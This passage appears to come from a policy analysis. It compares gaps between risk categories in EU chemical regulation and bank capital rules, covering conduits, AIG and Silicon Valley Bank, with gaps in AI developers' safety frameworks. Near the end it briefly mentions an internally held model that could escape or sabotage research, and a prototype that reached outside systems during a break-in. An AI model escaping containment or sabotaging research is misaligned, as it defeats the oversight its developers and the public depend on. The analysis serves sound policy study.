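An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that causes harm by interfering with hormones. The EU adopted a strategy on endocrine disruptors in 1999, and its pesticide law of 2009 barred most of them from use. But the law had no full scientific definition of an endocrine disruptor, so officials could not reliably tell which pesticides it barred.

A separate law on biocides, such as disinfectants, gave the European Commission until December 2013 to set criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and an EU court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. One of the main disputes was over potency. Some governments and companies wanted to count only chemicals that disrupt hormones at low doses. Others argued that a class should describe what a chemical can do, and that regulators should consider the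 dose when they decide how to control it. The Commission set criteria for biocides in 2017 and for pesticides in 2018, without a potency cut-off.

These criteria did not apply to most other chemicals. In April 2023, more than 23 years after the original strategy, new classes for endocrine disruptors took effect in the EU's general system for classifying and labelling chemicals. One class covers harm to people and another covers harm to the environment, and each has one category for known or presumed disruptors and another for suspected ones.

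The same regulation added classes for substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic, or very persistent and very mobile. A mobile substance binds weakly to soil, so it can travel into groundwater, and ordinary water treatment may not remove it. The classes would cover chemicals like GenX without a catch-all clause. A substance can enter the "very persistent and very mobile" class without proof that it is toxic, on the reasoning that if someone later discovers a harm, it will be too late to remove the substance from the water. This fix was much quicker, since the German Environment Agency had published detailed criteria in 2019.

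The regulation gave companies until May 2025 to classify new substances, until November 2026 to classify substances already on the market, and until May 2028 to classify mixtures already on the market. In 2025, Germany proposed classifying trifluoroacetic acid, a small PFAS now widespread in water, as "very persistent and very mobile". The EU has also asked the United Nations to add similar classes to its international system, because exporters must otherwise label their products differently for different countries.

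A new hazard class does not automatically lead to new tests. Companies generally classify a chemical's health and environmental hazards from the data they already have, and many chemicals have never had a thorough test for hormone effects. A chemical without a warning label may therefore be safe or unstudied.

### Comparison with AI categories

| Gap in chemical regulation | Progress towards a repair | Closest gap in AI |
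|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate missing from both agencies' lists | Still unlisted 13 years after the explosion | Hazards left off a framework because they are hard to test |
| Dangerous combinations of chemicals | Federal rules still unrevised 24 years after the board's study | Abilities that are dangerous together |
| Chemicals exempt because they were already in use | Major reform after 40 years, still incomplete | New models compared with older ones that nobody fully assessed |
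| Small doses of similar chemicals | Partial, mainly for pesticides | Small harms spread across many users, models or products |
| Persistent chemicals and endocrine disruptors | New EU classes in 2023 | Slow harms that meet no framework's criteria |

EPA left out ammonium nitrate because it lacked a good way to assess the danger, and OpenAI's "measurable" criterion excludes risks for much the same reason. But ammonium nitrate had already killed more than 1,000 people, so EPA could have listed it on that record alone and improved the estimates later. AI developers have no comparable record for most of the disasters they fear. The West warehouse case also resembles that of a developer that tests carefully for a listed risk but overlooks a related one, as when cyber tests left out cryptanalysis.

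Reactive chemicals are a better guide to joint thresholds in AI than the oestrogen experiment. Two incompatible chemicals can each be stable alone, just as hacking skill and long-range autonomy are each less dangerous without the other. The eight chemicals in the experiment all had the same effect, so their doses could be added. The experiment is closer to a billion users each losing a little money, or to several companies' chatbots each making people slightly more dependent.

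The EU's code of practice contains a milder version of the exemption for existing chemicals. A company can do less work on a model that is about as safe as an older one, even if nobody has looked for some of the older model's harms. But unlike the 1976 US chemical law, the code requires the company to know a good deal about the older model.

The biggest difference from AI models is that a chemical's properties stay the same. Ammonium nitrate exploded in 2013 for the same reasons as in 1947, so a good test from one decade is still useful in the next. By contrast, Anthropic published system cards for three models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, between September and November 2026. A single model can also behave differently with new instructions or tools. A study as long as the one on PFOA would finish years after companies had replaced the model, although it could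 still reveal harms that later models share.

This makes slow repairs more dangerous in AI, but it also makes quick repairs possible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas nobody can recall the PFAS already in groundwater. A developer can also add a category to its own framework without a new law or a ten-year rulemaking. Neither advantage helps much once a model's weights are public, because people can keep using their copies.

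These cases are also all failures, so they cannot show how often hazard lists work. The same lists made thousands of plants prepare for leaks of ammonia and other well-known poisons, and the accidents this prevented are hard to count. The cases are better evidence about how to write a list. The board wanted rules that covered reactions as well as named chemicals, and the EU could act on GenX because its law had a catch-all clause. An AI framework could likewise require tests of whole tasks with realistic tools, and let assessors add hazards that fit no existing category.

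## Gaps between risk categories in financial regulation

When two kinds of business carry similar risks but one faces lighter requirements, banks have a reason to move towards that one. Economists call this shift regulatory arbitrage. It helped to cause the financial crisis of 2007–09, and some of the gaps that allowed it reopened in a different form in 2023.

### What capital rules do

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and other lenders. The rest, called capital, comes from its shareholders. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of loans with $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors, but a $10 million loss would leave the bank owing more than it owns. Capital rules set the minimum that shareholders must provide. Shareholders expect a higher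 return than depositors do, so banks usually try to use as little capital as they can.

The central banks of ten leading economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. The committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required international banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its credit risk, the risk that the borrower will not repay. A corporate loan counted in full, a home mortgage usually at half its value, and a loan to the government of a developed country could count as zero.

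The Committee knew that its list was incomplete. It named interest-rate risk, exchange-rate risk and several others, and left them to national supervisors for the time being. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Committee added market risk, which covers losses on the bonds, shares, currencies and commodities that a bank trades, in 1996. Basel II, the 2004 revision, added a charge for operational risk, which includes fraud and failures of staff or computer systems. The Committee did not agree common minimum standards for liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when its lenders want their money back, until 2010, after many banks had run short.

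### A promise that needed no capital

The 1988 rules also covered promises to lend, because a bank can lose money on a loan it has not yet made. The Committee treated promises of more than a year as half as risky as a loan. It gave shorter promises a weight of zero because it considered them generally low-risk.

Suppose a bank sets up a separate company to hold $100 million of corporate loans and promises to provide the money if the company cannot borrow it elsewhere. The amount of capital the bank must hold depends on the form of the promise.

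| The bank's position | Share that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the loans itself | 100% | $8 million |
| Fully guarantees the loans | 100% | $8 million |
| Promises funding for more than a year | 50% | $4 million |
| Promises funding for a year or less, 1988 rules | 0% | None |
| The same promise, US proposal of 2003 | 20% | $1.6 million |
| The same promise, US rule of 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |

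A bank could promise funding for 364 days and renew the promise every year. This would carry much the same risk as a longer promise, but the bank would not have to hold any capital against it.

The separate companies were called conduits. A typical conduit bought loans, mortgages and similar assets that would take three to five years to pay off. It borrowed the money for 30 days or less, mainly from money market funds, and kept replacing old debts with new ones. If lenders stopped renewing, the bank had to provide the money.

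The bank did not have to pay if the conduit's assets were in default, so in principle its promise covered a temporary shortage of cash but not bad loans. But banks defined default so that the conduit's debts almost always fell due before its assets counted as in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that the promises therefore protected the conduits' lenders almost as well as full guarantees, which required at least ten times as much capital.

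In *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), four US regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS) acknowledged that a short-term promise to fund a conduit exposes a bank to credit risk, since the conduit may call on it at the first sign that its assets are going bad. They had proposed counting 20% of the amount promised towards the bank's risk-weighted assets. Seven commenters called this too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The regulators settled on 10%, citing the low losses so far. In the same rule, they permanently let banks exclude conduits' assets from their risk-weighted totals, even where new accounting standards put those assets on the banks' books.

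### How much banks moved and who paid

In July 2007, conduits had about $1.3 trillion of short-term debt outstanding, twice as much as at the start of 2004. Banks moved only some of this debt to conduits to save capital. At the beginning of 2007, commercial banks sponsored about three-quarters of the total, and about 61% of the total carried the kind of promise that reduced capital requirements. Even so, Citigroup's conduits owed $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro owed more than twice its core capital.

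Acharya and colleagues found several signs that capital rules were an important motive:

- Banks with less equity for their size sponsored more conduits with the capital-saving promise.
- They did not sponsor more conduits with full guarantees, which saved no capital.
- Growth stopped in late 2001, when accounting officials began a review that threatened the arrangement, and resumed in late 2004, after the regulators' decision.
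- Banks in Spain and Portugal, where conduits needed as much capital as ordinary loans, sponsored none.

If banks had wanted conduits simply as investments, banks short of capital should have sponsored more conduits of both kinds, with and without full guarantees.

The researchers also roughly estimated the profit. Holding full capital against $100 million of assets would have cost a bank about $400,000 a year more than borrowing the money. The few banks that published figures earned about $100,000 a year on each $100 million. With full capital, they would have lost about $300,000 a year, so the business was profitable only because of the gap in the rules.

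On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value some of their American mortgage assets. Lenders then stopped renewing their loans to conduits, whose debts fell to $833 billion by December. The lenders lost little, because conduits that owed 97.5% of the debt repaid it in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the conduits' sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion in total, including $51.5–154.4 billion lost by commercial banks. The low and high estimates assume losses of 5% and 15% on the conduits' assets. Nobody published the true rates, so the size of the losses is much less certain than who bore them.

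### AIG and the trading book

Gaps between regulators could also leave part of a company's business largely unregulated. The American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurer, with over $1 trillion in assets. Its unit AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, in which the seller pays if a borrower or security defaults. These swaps work much like insurance, but a federal law passed in 2000 largely exempted them from regulation. State insurance officials could not regulate them either, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) account of the official inquiry into the crisis.

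AIG also owned a small savings bank, which put the whole group under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mainly oversaw such banks. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the government's rescues, found that the agency started with the savings bank and tried to protect it from the rest of AIG. European officials accepted the agency as equivalent to their own regulators and so oversaw little of the swaps business.

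AIG had sold swaps on securities backed by risky mortgages. As those securities lost value in 2008, its customers demanded cash as protection in case AIG defaulted. Another part of the group had lent out securities belonging to its life insurers and invested the borrowers' cash in mortgages, and the borrowers also wanted that cash back. Federal loans, investments and asset purchases for AIG reached about $180 billion.

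The Congressional Oversight Panel doubted that a better regulatory structure would have prevented the risks from building up, because AIG's own managers did not understand them. The panel still blamed the agency for failing to use its powers over the parent company, though it also reported the agency's view that the swaps themselves were outside its authority. The agency also had little reason to look closely, because its main concern was a savings bank that made up a tiny part of AIG.

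The trading book was a gap within the capital rules. Banks put assets they intend to sell soon in the trading book and most ordinary loans in the banking book. From the late 1990s, a bank could use its own statistical model to calculate capital for the trading book. The model estimated the ten-day loss that the bank would exceed only 1% of the time, and the basic charge was at least three times that amount. If the estimated loss on a $100 million holding was $200,000, the minimum basic charge was $600,000, compared with $8 million for a corporate loan of the same size. An extra charge for risks specific to each issuer narrowed the difference but often left it large.

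The trading book's lower capital charge was based on the assumption that a bank could sell its assets before losses grew. Prices of many mortgage securities had been stable for years, so the models showed little risk, but in August 2007 there were hardly any buyers. US regulators had already recognized that banks might use the trading book for arbitrage, and in 2004 they barred banks from moving their commitments to conduits into it. The Basel Committee raised trading-book charges more generally in 2009 and revised the rules again in 2016.

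### Interest-rate risk and Silicon Valley Bank

A government bond can be almost certain to repay its owner and still lose value. Suppose a ten-year, $100 million bond pays 1.5% a year, and soon after it is issued, new ten-year bonds pay 4.5%. A buyer would now offer only about $76 million for the old one. The owner can avoid the loss only if it can wait ten years for full repayment.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had over $200 billion in assets at its peak. It held 55% of its assets in securities, more than double the share at similar banks, and many of those securities would not mature for over ten years. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022. In March 2023, depositors withdrew their money, SVB had to sell securities at a loss, and it collapsed within days. Its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a beSpacific summary of an official review.

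SVB reported plenty of capital. Banks classify most bonds outside the trading book as either "available for sale" or "held to maturity". SVB had chosen, as the rules allowed, to leave unrealised losses on its available-for-sale bonds out of its capital. No bank had to deduct unrealised losses on held-to-maturity bonds. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) cites a study that found banks moved $900 billion of securities into the held-to-maturity group during 2022, avoiding $175 billion in recorded losses. Banks with less capital were more likely to do this, just as they had been more likely to sponsor conduits.

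Closing only the first gap would have had a modest effect. If SVB had counted its losses on securities available for sale, its capital ratio would have been 1.7 percentage points lower at the end of 2022, and it would still have qualified as well capitalised. About 85% of its securities losses were on those classified as held to maturity. Elson argues in *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that a measure including interest-rate risk would have let supervisors demand more capital much earlier. That is plausible for a measure covering all of SVB's bonds, but much less so for one that excluded those held to maturity.

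Interest-rate risk was a major cause of the American savings bank crisis of the 1980s, and the Basel Committee promised to study it in 1988. Markets Media reported that the Committee proposed two approaches in 2015, one of which was a fixed capital charge. A year later it chose the other, under which supervisors judge each bank separately. Stefan Ingves, who chaired the Committee at the time, has since said there was "no appetite" for dealing with the risk in the 2010s and that it "probably" belongs under the mandatory rules (Central Banking's *Rate risk under Pillar 2 left ‘hole in the system’*). His successor also thought a fixed charge could have helped to control Silicon Valley Bank's risks, according to *Regulators’ remorse*.

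The version of the Basel Committee's *Interest rate risk in the banking book* in force since January 2026 still leaves interest-rate risk to supervisors because the risk varies so much between banks. Long-term bonds are fairly safe for a bank whose depositors stay but dangerous for one whose depositors can leave in a day, and a single formula could misjudge both. Banks must now calculate the effect of six standard changes in interest rates, and supervisors must act if they find excessive risk. But SVB's supervisors had also noticed a problem and planned to lower their rating of how the bank managed interest-rate risk, and it failed before they did so.

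### How well the repairs work

After the 2008 crisis, regulators adopted several measures that depend less on sorting each risk correctly.

Stress tests estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis. They can combine falling house prices, bankrupt borrowers and frightened lenders in one scenario, so a bank gains less by moving a risk from one category to another. However, a test finds only the weaknesses its scenario exposes. Interest rates stayed low in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, so that test would not have revealed a bank's vulnerability to rising rates.

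A bank can also weaken its own tests. SVB failed its internal tests of whether it could find enough cash in a crisis. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's finding that SVB changed its assumptions to reduce its measured risks rather than fully address the underlying risks. A stress test therefore needs an outsider who can check the assumptions and insist on a response.

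A leverage limit is simpler than risk-based rules because it compares a bank's capital with its total assets and commitments, whatever their risk. The international minimum is 3%, so a bank holding $100 million of government bonds needs $3 million of capital against them, even if the risk-based rules require none. Acharya and colleagues cite research in which this kind of ratio predicted banks' share returns during the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios.

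On its own, a leverage limit would encourage banks to hold riskier assets, because a safe bond would require as much capital as a risky loan. In 1988, the Basel Committee gave a similar reason for preferring risk weights. Banks now have to meet both a leverage limit and a risk-weighted requirement, so the leverage limit sets a minimum level of capital when the risk weights are too low.

Even a limit without risk categories must define what it counts. American banks already had a leverage limit before the crisis, but it covered only assets on their balance sheets. Accounting rules let a bank remove a conduit from its balance sheet if someone else took on the conduit's expected losses. By one estimate, these were about 0.1% of the assets, because past defaults had been so rare. A bank could therefore sell investors the first $100,000 of losses on a $100 million conduit, take the conduit off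 its balance sheet and keep nearly all the risk of severe losses. Citigroup restructured its two largest conduits this way and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books. The current international limit also counts off-balance-sheet commitments, which closes much of this gap. But it would not have revealed SVB's losses on bonds held to maturity, because banks record those bonds at close to their original cost.

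Councils that watch the whole financial system can look for risks that fall between regulators. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 and let it place important companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. The council did this to AIG in 2013 and reversed the decision in 2017. This power directly addresses the gap in AIG's case, because oversight can depend on a company's importance rather than on whether it owns a savings bank. The council was less effective with SVB. It had repeatedly warned about interest-rate risk, but the bank's supervisors still had to act on the warnings.

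### Whether AI developers adapt to the boundaries

AI developers also have duties that depend on how they classify a model or release. A company may have to test a new model more thoroughly than an update, or publish more about a full release than about a preview. If developers behaved like the banks, they would choose some labels to avoid the stricter requirements.

Two AI releases fit this pattern. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro public as an experimental release and published its safety documentation some weeks later. The company said it had already tested the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, although it was better at programming than the earlier GPT-4o.

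OpenAI's rules on safeguards for internal use can similarly be read in different ways, both on whether a large test counts as internal use and on whether the rules covered GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic could likewise avoid an outside review by applying its AI research threshold to individual models rather than to the whole company.

These cases show that labels and definitions can reduce a developer's duties, but not that developers chose them for that purpose. A preview can also help a company find faults before a full release, and OpenAI already had models that reasoned better than GPT-4.1. Acharya and colleagues could compare more than 100 banks over several years, under different national rules and kinds of guarantee. There is no comparable study of AI developers.

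Researchers could look for similar evidence among AI models. An unusual number trained with just under 10²⁶ computing operations would suggest that developers were avoiding California's law. Researchers could also check whether companies label more releases as previews or updates after a new testing duty takes effect. Both studies would require better data, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used in training, whereas banks file detailed standard reports every quarter.

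Categories that depend on a company's intentions deserve particular attention because the danger depends on what happens, even if the company is sincere. Banks put assets in the trading book because they intended to sell them, then could not find buyers. SVB intended to keep many of its bonds until they matured, but it failed first. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but the prototype still reached outside systems.

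The comparison is also limited because AI developers can rewrite their own frameworks, and several have removed or redefined thresholds. Banks move assets between risk categories because they cannot rewrite international capital rules. For now, revising a definition is therefore a more obvious way for a developer to avoid a duty than using a misleading label. This may change as more duties come from laws that companies cannot amend.

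Moving a loan into a conduit left the bank with nearly the same risk, but keeping a model inside a company reduces some dangers. Outsiders cannot use it to plan an attack, although it could still escape or sabotage research, and the company's own staff could misuse it. Different rules for internal and public use are reasonable, provided that the internal rules cover those remaining dangers.

Capital can also absorb losses from any cause. Capital that a bank holds against bad loans can cover losses from fraud or a fall in bond prices, including losses from a risk that regulators never considered. Most AI safeguards lack this advantage. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing to stop a model from breaking into a computer network. The nearest equivalents in AI are broad measures such as isolating models and monitoring all their tool use. OpenAI's new monitoring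 rule resembles a leverage limit because it applies whatever the suspected danger.
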